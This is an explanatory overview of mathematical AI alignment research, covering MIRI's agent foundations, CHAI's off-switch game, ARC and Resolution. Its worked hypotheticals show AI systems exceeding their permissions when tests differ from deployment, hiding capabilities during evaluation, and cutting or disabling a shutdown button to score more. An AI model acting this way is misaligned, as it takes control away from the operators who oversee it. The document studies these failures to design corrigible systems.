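# Mathematical research agendas for AI alignment and the organisations that pursue them

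## What mathematical alignment research tries to establish

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its developers or users intend. Most people who work on it train, test and monitor existing AI systems and judge their methods by measured results. A smaller group, made up of independent researchers and people at a few nonprofits and university departments, treats alignment as a mathematical problem. They define what an agent, a concept, an explanation or an honest answer is, and then try to prove what follows from the definitions. They are mainly concerned with systems that nobody has built yet, above all superintelligence, which is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

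### A failure that tests can miss

Suppose a company trains an AI system to administer other firms' servers. Before release, engineers run it through 10,000 simulated jobs, and it finishes every one while staying within its permissions. The logs on the simulated machines begin only an hour before each job. During training, the system has learned a rule that amounts to staying within its permissions when the logs are short and otherwise taking whatever access finishes the job fastest. The logs on customers' servers go back years, so the system exceeds its permissions there, which it never did in the tests.

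This can happen without any intention to deceive, but a system that recognised the tests and behaved well in order to pass them would produce the same test results. Arb Research, which publishes a yearly review of technical safety work, lists a line of research on this second possibility, because a model that can tell a test from real use might hide dangerous capabilities during the test.

More tests help against failures that are merely rare. If a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent test inputs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p needs about 3/p passes in a row. For a rate of one in a million, that means three million tests, and a system with that rate would still fail about a thousand times in a billion requests. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tries to predict a neural network's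 behaviour from its internal structure, gives a harder case in its post *Competing with sampling*. In this example, a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with probability one in a million. The joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so a tester would need roughly 10¹⁸ random runs to estimate it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply the results. ARC concedes that real networks will have far messier structure than this.

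Such a rare event would hardly matter if inputs in real use were drawn the same way as in testing. The 3/p rule assumes they are, but in the server example all the test logs were short and almost none of the later ones were, so ten million more tests with short logs would have made no difference.

ARC gives a small example of how inference from samples can go wrong. A function takes strings of n bits, and a rough calculation from its structure puts its average output at 0. Someone runs it on a hundred strings and gets 1 each time. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1, assuming that the hundred strings are representative. The kind of estimator that ARC wants would return 100/2ⁿ, about one ten-millionth when n is 30, until someone supplies a structural reason for the unseen strings to behave like the seen ones. ARC thinks this reasoning, which would be unreasonable for an opinion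 poll, is appropriate for a trained network because training has optimised the network's parameters to look good to its trainers, and quite possibly to fool them. Most things that people sample have not been optimised in this way.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked mainly on alignment for most of its twenty-odd years, finds a related limit in tests of what an AI system can do. Evaluators can establish a lower bound on its capabilities by getting it to perform a task, but not an upper bound, because a failure may only mean that they prompted it badly.

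Tests also need someone to judge the results. In the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving, the chief scientist of a new alignment nonprofit called Resolution, says people can mostly judge and correct what a model produces while it is below human intelligence. Once models pass that level, he expects the feedback that trains each new generation to come more and more from earlier models.

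A theorem can cover cases that nobody has tested. For example, a proof that a sorting routine is correct holds for every possible list. Gillen argues in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that engineers in most fields can reason precisely about unseen scenarios and base design decisions on that reasoning, but that this basic ability is missing in AI. Resolution wants principled reasons to expect that the alignment its researchers observe in situations they control will carry over to situations they cannot easily control. Any theorem about an AI system has to make assumptions about the world the system acts in, which no one can fully describe, and about what people want from it, which no one has fully written down. The sorting proof avoids these problems because everyone agrees on what a sorted list is and the routine only handles lists.

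### The basic vocabulary

The example of a delivery robot can introduce most of the terms. Each morning the robot carries a parcel across a warehouse by one of two corridors. The long corridor is always open, and the short one is quicker except on days when pallets block it.

The robot is an **agent**, a system that chooses actions based on its goals and beliefs. A **utility function** represents its goals by assigning a number to each outcome, say 10 for a trip through a clear short corridor, 5 for a trip through the long one, and 0 for a parcel stuck behind pallets. An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies each outcome's number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total.

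A **prior** is the set of probabilities that an agent gives its hypotheses before it sees evidence. This robot has two hypotheses, that the short corridor is clear on 90% of days or on 30% of days, and it gives each a probability of one half. The overall chance of a clear corridor is then 0.6, so the short route has an expected utility of 6. The robot takes it and finds pallets blocking the way. **Bayesian updating** multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The products are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the 90% hypothesis and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for the 30% hypothesis, so the probability of the 90% hypothesis falls from one half to one eighth. The chance of a clear corridor tomorrow drops to 0.375 and the short route's expected utility to 3.75, so the robot switches to the long route.

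**Realizability** is the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Suppose that a lorry unloads pallets exactly every second day, a pattern that neither of the robot's hypotheses describes. The robot learns each evening whether the short corridor was clear and updates its probabilities. After twenty days it gives the 30% hypothesis a probability above 99.9%, although the corridor was clear on half of those days. It updated correctly, but the true pattern was not among its hypotheses. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, an entry in a wiki for mathematicians, defines the non-realizable setting as one in which the true distribution does not necessarily lie in the agent's model class. The robot's designer could add the missing hypothesis by hand. This remedy is not available for an agent acting in the wider world, which contains other agents and computers at least as complicated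 as the agent itself.

**Regret** is how much worse an agent does than the best policy in some comparison set. Once the robot has settled on the long corridor, it earns 5 a day, or 500 over a hundred days. A policy that switches corridors in step with the lorry earns 750, so the robot's regret against that policy is 250. Its regret is zero against policies that use the same corridor every day, because each of them also earns 500. A proof of low regret therefore means little unless the reader knows which policies are in the comparison set.

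Developers build a modern AI system by training a **neural network**, a function with many adjustable parameters called **weights**, rather than by writing out a list of hypotheses and utilities. The **loss** measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones, and training changes the weights in small steps that lower it. For example, a network with one weight w might output w·x and be trained on two examples, in which input 1 should give 2 and input 2 should give 4. At w = 1 the loss, measured as mean squared error, is 2.5. One training step (0.1 times the slope of the loss) moves w to 1.5 and lowers the loss to 0.625, and further steps bring w close to 2 and the loss close to zero.

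Adding a second weight v makes the output w·x + v·(x − 1)(x − 2). The new term is zero at both training inputs, so with w = 2, every value of v gives a loss of zero. But for input 10, the network outputs 20 if v is 0 and 92 if v is 1. The training data give no reason to prefer either network, and the server failure has the same form.

An **asymptotic guarantee** is a proof that a procedure becomes safe enough as data, time or capacity grow without limit. A simple analogue is estimating a coin's bias from n tosses, where the chance of an error above 0.05 is at most 2e^(−0.005n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. This bound is useless at 100 tosses, because it is larger than one, but it falls to about 1.3% at 1,000. Many asymptotic results give no such formula and prove only that some sufficient n exists.

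For AI, Resolution wants a guarantee that a training protocol converges to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour as factors such as training time and the amount of data grow large enough. Convergence proofs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from rewards, but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not intend to produce one. It plans to make assumptions about the training process, prove the guarantee from them, and then bring actual practice as close to those assumptions as it can.

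### Definitions, obstacles and guarantees

Some of the field's results are definitions. MIRI calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with whatever its creators consider a correction, even though a rational agent has, by default, reasons to resist shutdown and changes to its preferences. Such a definition gives developers a specific goal, but it doesn't establish that any system they could build meets it, or that their own system does. Anything proved from a poor definition is wasted, which may be why Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions could be the hardest part of mathematics.

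One of ARC's drafts shows how a definition can go wrong. ARC wanted to state that every network has a short explanation from which an estimator can predict the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The first version allowed the explanation to be the answer itself, a single number that the estimator copies out. ARC fixed this by giving the network a second input, a randomly chosen context, and requiring accuracy on average over contexts, so that one memorised number no longer suffices. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC admits it still has not formally defined.

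Other results are obstacles, meaning proofs or arguments that no method of a certain type can work. The two-weight network above gives a very simple example, because no procedure that looks only at outputs on inputs 1 and 2 can recover v. A more serious obstacle comes from cryptography. According to ARC, most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer learns more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, an auditor who read the weights would learn no more than one who ran tests. ARC proposes to address this by watching the training process and recording structure as it forms.

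The scrambling argument is about the worst case, and ordinary training may well produce networks that an auditor can read. It does count against any plan that promises to certify arbitrary finished weights from an unknown source. ARC uses this style of argument in its own research. It rejects an algorithm as soon as its researchers can see a plausible story about how the algorithm eventually fails, which lets them discard most ideas without building anything. ARC accepts that it may overlook methods that depend on structure in realistic networks. The field also treats obstacles as useful results. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* commits the money to either progress on alignment or evidence of why alignment is hard.

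Outsiders tend to expect mathematics to guarantee that a system has a given property if certain assumptions hold. Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* aims to prove that alignment protocols work "under clear, well-defined assumptions". The assumptions are the useful part for a developer, because they form a list of things to check. If one of them fails for a system, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to that system.

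The gap between a proof and the system a developer trains can be hard to see. In debate, a proposed method of oversight, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. A researcher might prove that honesty is an equilibrium of this game, meaning that honest argument is the best strategy for both systems. Resolution points out that the method is still useless if training never reaches that equilibrium in practice. The proof is only about the game, so a separate argument is needed to connect it to the training run. Resolution expects its own proofs to be about toy models, so experiments could add confidence even after a formal proof. Researchers disagree about whether results with such gaps can matter before superintelligence arrives.

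### The organisations and their questions

The institutions behind this work changed a good deal in 2026. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had founded an organisation called Sequent with Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how training shapes networks. Two weeks after the launch, Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the founders had renamed it Resolution after discovering a formal verification startup called Sequent. Resolution has since taken in a team of five, including Jeremy Gillen, that continues MIRI's older research on agents. MIRI announced in 2024 that alignment research had gone too slowly and was extremely unlikely to succeed in time, and it now puts most of its effort into policy.

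The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a university research group whose stated goal is to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) consists of Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. Kosoy lists the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public agency, among CORAL's funders. Simplex studies the internal representations of language models.

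| Organisation | Central question | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | How can an agent reason about itself, modify itself and still accept correction? | Works mainly to halt the development of more general AI; alignment research is a fairly small part of its activity |
| CHAI | How can people build machines whose behaviour provably benefits them? | Multi-university group with its base at UC Berkeley |
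| CORAL | What can a learning agent guarantee when the world is larger than its hypotheses? | Two researchers; a public request for money to hire a third raised nothing |
| Natural-latents researchers | When do two minds that observe the same world form concepts that translate into each other? | Individuals, chiefly John Wentworth and David Lorell |
| ARC | How can an algorithm predict a network's average behaviour from its weights? | Active; runs a public contest, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge |
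| Timaeus | How do the data and the shape of the loss determine what a network becomes? | Now in Resolution |
| Simplex | What beliefs about hidden states does a network form when it learns to predict? | Expanding, according to Resolution |
| Resolution | Which theories and experiments could justify confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence? | Hiring; aims for 40 to 80 staff within two years of its launch |
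| ARIA (funder) | Can an AI's outputs come with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a formal specification? | Arb Research lists it among the names behind "guaranteed-safe AI" |

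## MIRI's agent foundations: agents that reason about themselves

Both hypotheses in the delivery-robot example were about pallets, and neither described the robot or the computer that did the calculating. Most theories of rational choice also leave out the agent. The best-known model of an ideal learner, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, receives observations and rewards from an environment and sends back actions. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, weights a program of ℓ bits by 2^(−ℓ) so that simpler environments count for more, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Under some assumptions, it does reasonably well in every computable environment. But no computer can run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI itself.

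*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey written at MIRI, calls an agent dualistic if it acts on its world from outside. A real agent is embedded, meaning that it is smaller than its world, is made of the same material, and can think about and change itself. The survey sorts the resulting difficulties into four problems that overlap a good deal.

Choosing an action is the first problem for an embedded agent. AIXI treats the world as a function from actions to rewards and looks for the action with the highest reward. An embedded agent's own action is another fact about the world, and only one action ever happens. If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will not do B, the probability of B is zero, and the usual formula for the value of B given that it happens gives 0/0, which is undefined.

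The agent also has to fit its model of the world into a small part of that world. Its hypotheses therefore never include the true one, so realizability fails, as do the guarantees that depend on it. Its goals may also stop making sense when its model improves. An eighteenth-century machine instructed to conserve phlogiston would have had no clear way to follow its instructions after learning about oxygen. Demski and Garrabrant call this an ontological crisis, and point out that nearly everything people value (friends, music, money) exists only in high-level descriptions.

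Because the agent is made of parts, it can replace them or build other agents. A successor is only worth building if it is more capable, so the builder has to rely on something whose actions it cannot predict in detail. An embedded agent faces the same difficulty in staying the same agent while it learns for twenty years, because its future self is another part of its environment.

Finally, parts of an agent may work against the agent's own goal. An agent that sets up a subprogram to make money, in order to serve a larger goal, contains a second optimiser with a different goal. It can also create one by accident, because a search through a rich enough space of programs may find a program that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. Such a program would have a reason to look aligned whether or not it was. Training a neural network is a search through a very rich space, so of these problems,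 this one applies most directly to present-day systems.

### Löb's theorem and the trust problem

The mathematics is most precise for the problem of whether an agent can approve its successor. The agent reasons in a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules that covers arithmetic and the agent's surroundings, and takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. It then considers handing its work to a faster successor that uses the same theory and rule. If the agent can approve this successor, and the successor can approve the next one, the design repeats like tiles across a floor, and researchers say that the agent tiles. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that trust between such agents means a formal proof that whatever the later agent concludes will be true.

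The parent cannot check the successor's future actions one by one, so it needs a general principle that, for any action b, if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe. If □P means "T proves P", the principle is □P → P for every sentence P of the form "b is safe". This looks harmless because the parent already acts on whatever T proves.

Martin Löb, a logician, published the theorem that rules it out in 1955. If T can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then T can prove P. In symbols:

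□(□P → P) → □P

Let P be "venting the reactor over the town is safe". If T contains the trust principle, it proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, T then proves P. The same argument works for every action, so the parent can prove that any action is safe, and its proofs are no evidence of safety.

The theorem's proof is short. Gödel's methods give a sentence ψ that T can prove equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then P". Suppose T proves ψ. Then T also proves that it proves ψ, so it proves P. This reasoning can be formalised in T, so T proves □ψ → □P. Combining this with the assumption □P → P gives □ψ → P, which T proves equivalent to ψ. So T proves ψ, and therefore □ψ, and therefore P.

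Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* and looked for ways around it. The simplest is to give each generation a weaker theory than the last. T₁ consists of T₀ and the assertion that T₀'s proofs are reliable, T₂ adds the same assertion about T₁, and so on. Löb's theorem allows a theory to assert that a weaker one is reliable. But an agent that starts with T₁₀ can have only ten generations of successors, and each can prove less than its parent, the opposite of self-improvement. Another approach adds an unspecified whole number κ to the theory and lets the theory assert that, if κ is above zero, whatever it proves still holds with κ lowered by one. Every generation can then use the same theory, because κ is never given a specific value.

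An agent that trusts its future self too easily faces the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent has to flip a switch on some day, and any day will do. If it believes without grounds that its future self will flip the switch tomorrow, waiting seems as good as flipping it today. It reasons the same way the next day, and every day after, so it never flips the switch. Demski and Garrabrant describe a workable theory of trust as a narrow path between this paradox and Löb's obstacle. When they wrote, the positive results covered only limited decision procedures such as satisficers, which accept any option above a set threshold.

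Since 2024 Demski has tried to extend tiling to agents that maximise expected utility. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's remark that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can be 99% sure that its successor's conclusions are true without proving □P → P, the premise of Löb's theorem. Armstrong gave no positive result, but the paper sketches basic ones for several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent uses its initial beliefs to choose a whole policy (an action for every observation it might make) and then sticks to it. The agent has no reason to overturn its decision later because it still judges by those initial beliefs.

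However, there are far more possible policies than actions. With 5 actions and 20 possible observations, an ordinary agent compares 5 options at a time, while an updateless one has to compare 5²⁰ policies, about 95 trillion. It also has to make this comparison at the start, when it is least able to calculate. Demski and Garrabrant called this a major problem in 2019.

Demski wants to apply tiling results to more than self-modification. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to join the project, he describes using them to show when people can justifiably trust AI systems, and to model corrigibility by asking when an AI would choose to interfere with human decisions.

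### Logical induction

Switching from proofs to probabilities exposes another gap, because probability theory covers uncertainty about things one could observe, such as pallets in a corridor, but not uncertainty about the result of a known calculation. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Because this is a mathematical truth, 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and the laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian is therefore as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. An embedded agent cannot reason like this, because much of what it wants to know is the result of calculations that it or its successor has not yet finished.

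In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed a standard for such beliefs and an algorithm that meets it. The paper is probably MIRI's most substantial piece of mathematics. It treats an agent's beliefs as prices on a stock market that opens once a day. Every sentence of a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A price of 10 cents on day n means that the agent gives the sentence a probability of 10% that day. The agent has to buy and sell at its posted prices. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems as they are proved.

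A trader is a program that reads the prices each day and issues orders. Its running time on day n must be polynomial in n, so n² or n¹⁰ is acceptable but 2ⁿ is not. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, because a trader who bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 or above would profit either way. A trader whose orders change continuously from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between, and the market can set that price.

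Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process publishes a proof on day 100. Until then, no published theorem rules out the shares being worthless, so the trader has at most $50 at risk. By day 1,000 it has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000, and it gains another 50 cents each day. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings is bounded below but not above, across all days and all assignments of true and false that the theorems published by each day allow.

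A trader can profit without a proof of the sentences it buys. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total. Once the database contains "φ or ψ", the bundle is worth at least $10, even if nobody can ever prove either sentence.

A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that for any deductive process, some computable sequence of prices meets this criterion.

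The digits of π illustrate the criterion. On day n the agent has to price the sentence "digit number A(n) of π is a 7", where A(n) grows so fast that the agent cannot calculate the digit in time. Suppose the market kept pricing these sentences at 30 cents. A trader could sell a share for 30 cents and owe $1 in the one case in ten where the digit is a 7, for an average gain of 20 cents. To limit its possible losses, it would have to keep few bets open at once and wait for them to settle. Since no such trader may exploit a logical inductor, the price on day n must approach 10 cents as n grows. The price of each sentence later moves to $0 or $1, when the agent has the resources to settle it.

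The theorem assumes that the sevens look random, meaning that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence where they are more common. Nobody has proved this for π, or even that a tenth of its digits are sevens.

The algorithm bets against every trader at once. It lists all polynomial-time traders, gives each one a budget, and scales down each trader's orders so that the trader's losses can never exceed that budget. It then combines the orders into those of a single trading firm, giving smaller and smaller weights to traders further down the list. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too. On day n the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm's orders would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars however the sentences turn out. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, and it applies because the orders vary continuously with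 prices. The firm's total gains therefore stay below $1, so neither the firm nor any trader on the list exploits the market.

The algorithm finds those prices by brute force. It tries one list of prices after another and checks each against every combination of true and false for the sentences the firm trades. With only 30 sentences, there are about a billion combinations. The algorithm has no method for deciding which sentences are worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

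All logical inductors have another weakness, which faster hardware would not fix. The price of a provable sentence is guaranteed to approach $1 only in the limit, and "Logical Induction" proves that no computable function can give, in advance, the day by which it will be within a given distance of $1. Such a function would make it possible to decide whether any sentence is provable, by searching for a proof while checking whether the price had missed a deadline. The price of an unprovable sentence would eventually miss one, because it stays a fixed distance below $1 in the limit. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no such decision procedure exists.

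Still, unlike the proof-based agents, logical inductors learn accurate beliefs about their own current beliefs, and they come to trust their future beliefs over their present ones without running into Löb's theorem. Demski now builds on this by modelling the progress of human science and philosophy as one logical inductor and the progress of AI as another, and asking when the first should trust the second (*Abram Demski*, his page at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers).

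### Goals and the shutdown button

Even a trustworthy reasoner needs a goal, and people cannot write theirs down exactly, so they have to give the system a proxy that correlates with what they want in ordinary cases. By Goodhart's law, this correlation tends to break when someone optimises for the proxy, and Demski and Garrabrant's worst examples are those in which mild optimisation gives no warning of the break. One partial remedy, the quantilizer, optimises less. It starts from a distribution of actions that people trust on average, such as what a human employee might do, and picks at random from the 1% that the proxy ranks highest. If the proxy's average error over the trusted distribution is 0.02 points, the quantilizer overrates its choice by at most 0.02/0.01 = 2 points on average, because in the worst case all the error sits in that top 1%. Someone still has to supply the distribution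 and the error estimate. A quantilizer also has no special reason to build successors that quantilize, so it probably does not tile.

An AI system whose goal is likely to be wrong should at least let people correct it. MIRI calls this property corrigibility. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) simplified the problem to a shutdown button. They looked for a utility function under which an agent shuts down if its operators press the button, neither prevents nor causes a press, builds successors that also obey the button, and otherwise does its assigned task.

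Suppose an AI manages a parcel depot and gets one point for each parcel delivered. It delivers 100 parcels on a normal day, but there is a 20% chance that the operators press a button that shuts it down, and then it delivers none. If it leaves the button alone, it earns 80 points on average. Cutting the button's wire takes the time of five deliveries and earns it 95 points, so it cuts the wire. If the designers instead gave it 150 points for shutting down on request, it would do best by provoking the operators into pressing the button.

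Utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed and Soares and colleagues analysed, sets the payment separately for each plan. After a press, the agent receives a payment that makes the outcome worth exactly what it could have expected if nobody had pressed. Every plan therefore scores the expected number of parcels given that nobody presses. Leaving the wire alone scores 100 and cutting it scores 95, so the agent doesn't cut it. The agent also gains nothing by provoking the operators to press.

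The scheme fails because the agent plans as if nobody will press the button. If maintaining the wire means making one fewer delivery, the agent scores 99 with a working button and 100 without, so it lets the wire decay. Likewise, it puts no effort into making its successors obey the button, because that would leave less for delivering parcels.

The top-up can also give the agent a reason to get itself shut down. Suppose the agent delivers 100 parcels on a normal day and 50 on a strike day, and strikes happen on half of all days, so it averages 75. If it can get the operators to press the button on every strike day, it delivers 100 parcels on each day without a press. The top-up then raises the score for strike days to 100 as well, so the plan scores 100. Designers can remove this incentive by basing the top-up on what would have happened on the same day without a press, but the wire still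 decays.

Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal they examined met all their conditions, and left the problem open. In the off-switch game, a later model from researchers at CHAI, the agent's reason to accept shutdown is instead its uncertainty about what its operators want.

### Decisions, predictions and copies

Saying what would have happened without a press requires a theory of counterfactuals, and embedded agents lack a good one even for their own actions. Demski and Garrabrant show this with an agent choosing between a $5 note and a $10 note. The agent searches for a proof that taking the $5 yields more than taking the $10, and takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. An agent that searches for long enough takes the $5, even though this procedure seems safe.

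Let P be "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". Suppose P is provable. Then the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The first half of P is true, since the agent gets $5. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent's theory can prove this. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, so the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. More thinking does not help, because although P looks false, the agent's own choice makes it true.

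Newcomb's problem in philosophy raises a related difficulty. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy offers two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor foresaw that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they bring about, recommends taking both boxes, because the money is already in place and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. Evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them, recommends taking only the opaque box. Players who do so average $990,000, while players who take both average $11,000.

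*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output of that function would yield the best outcome. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast depends on the same function as the player's choice, so an agent following the theory takes one box. The problem has practical relevance for software agents because people can copy, inspect and run them in advance.

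Functional decision theory sometimes disagrees with evidential decision theory. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Evidential decision theory recommends that people who enjoy smoking abstain, because smoking would be evidence that they have the gene. Functional decision theory permits them to smoke, because whether they have the gene does not depend on the output of their decision function.

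In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift only if he can tell that the passenger will pay him $1,000 in town. An agent that follows either of the older theories would see no benefit in paying once it reached town. The driver can tell this, so he leaves it in the desert. An agent that follows functional decision theory would pay, so the driver rescues it.

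The main objection is that the theory sometimes requires an act the agent knows is terrible. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) imagines that you must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in it if she predicted that you would take the right-hand one. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She has left a note saying that she predicted "right", and you can see the bomb. Under functional decision theory, you should still take the left-hand box, even though you will burn.

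Its defenders reply that this situation almost never arises for someone who would choose the left-hand box, because the predictor would have foreseen the choice and left the box empty. Such a person saves $100 in all but one case in 10²⁴, while someone who would choose the right-hand box always pays. A reader of MacAskill may accept the arithmetic and still say that someone looking at the bomb knows which case they are in. Calculating the winnings will not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether rationality applies to single acts or to the rule that produces them.

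Functional decision theory also has a technical gap, which may matter more to anyone who wants to build an agent. The theory tells the agent to consider what would follow if its decision function returned something other than what it does return. This is logically impossible, like 7 being even, and the example of the two banknotes shows how easily reasoning about impossibilities goes wrong. Demski and Garrabrant list such logical counterfactuals among the open problems, and without a solution the theory has no general procedure that a programmer could implement.

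### How the programme ended at MIRI

Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He decided this was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. It spent much of 2006 to 2012 building communities of people interested in reasoning and in existential risk. Agent foundations became its main focus in 2013.

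From 2017 to 2020, MIRI focused mainly on new research directions that relied more on engineering. In December 2020, Soares wrote that this work had largely failed, meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI began scaling back its alignment research around that time and began moving into communications and governance in 2023. The main reason it gave was the slow progress of alignment research, both at MIRI and across the field.

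Two other changes affected the decision. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of the staff had expected, and in a poll in autumn 2023 MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence. Politicians and the public also took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Until then, it had thought an international halt would be so hard to achieve that a technical solution offered more hope. At least one staff member publicly disagreed with the decision, arguing that research was what MIRI did best but that it should move towards safety standards and experiments.

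The agent foundations team left MIRI in mid-2024. MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's direction or legally sponsoring it as an independent group with its own funds, but decided it was best to part. An employee later explained that the leaders thought it good that someone did the work, but did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it. Critics found this odd, since a halt to AI development is useful mainly for what people do with the extra time.

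No single successor institution took over. Some of the former members' supporters set up AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, and applied for grants on behalf of several former members, but AFFINE raised relatively little. Demski is a research scientist there. In *understanding trust project update*, a note on his funding for 2025, he reports that he ran his tiling project with four mentees that spring and that two of them became his co-authors. He says the weekly meetings have continued. Sam Eisenstat has developed condensation, a theory of when different minds organise information in the same way.

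## Game-theoretic and causal models of what an AI has reason to do

The shutdown schemes that MIRI examined try to make an agent obedient when it already knows its utility function. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at CHAI instead study an agent that does not know what it should maximise. In their model, called an assistance game, a human and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The machine starts with a prior over the possible rewards and learns from what the human does.

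*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the game and showed that it gives the human a reason to teach. Older methods infer a person's reward function by watching her work and assuming that she does the task as well as she can. Suppose a person and a robot make office supplies, and a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. She first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she simply does her best, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot can infer only that she prefers staples, so with a uniform prior it estimates that a staple is worth 0.75 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 1, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on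 the robot's.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a planning problem for one agent with a partly hidden state. The robot only needs to track the current state and its beliefs about the reward. Such problems are still hard to solve, but much easier than the general case of two players with private information.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analysed the simplest assistance game in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The robot has one proposed action and three options. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off; or tell the human its plan and wait for her to allow the action or press the switch.

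Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A human who never errs allows the action if it is worth +10 and stops it if it is worth −10, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The extra 4 is the expected loss that her veto prevents. In general, deferring to a rational human is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

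This depends on the human's choice carrying information. If a random fault switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth 1, so the robot would do better to disable the switch and get 2.

People also make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability p, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − p and a bad one with probability p. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − p) − 4p = 6 − 10p, which beats acting only when p is below 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. Asking also takes up the human's time. If the time spent on each question is worth 4 points, the robot gains nothing by asking, even if the human never makes mistakes.

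### A machine that is certain and wrong

If the human errs with probability p, a robot that is certain the action is worth +10 expects only 10(1 − p) from deferring to her, so it acts on its own unless she never errs. It does this even if the action is actually worth −10, because it treats her press of the switch as a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot that estimates her preferences by machine learning leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

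A robot can also become certain by learning. Suppose the human errs 10% of the time, so deferring is worth 5. The robot calculates that if it disabled the switch and studied her for a week, it could tell good actions from bad with 99% accuracy, which would be worth 5.9. It therefore disables the switch and then studies her. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists such alternative sources of information as one of the conditions under which the off-switch result can fail.

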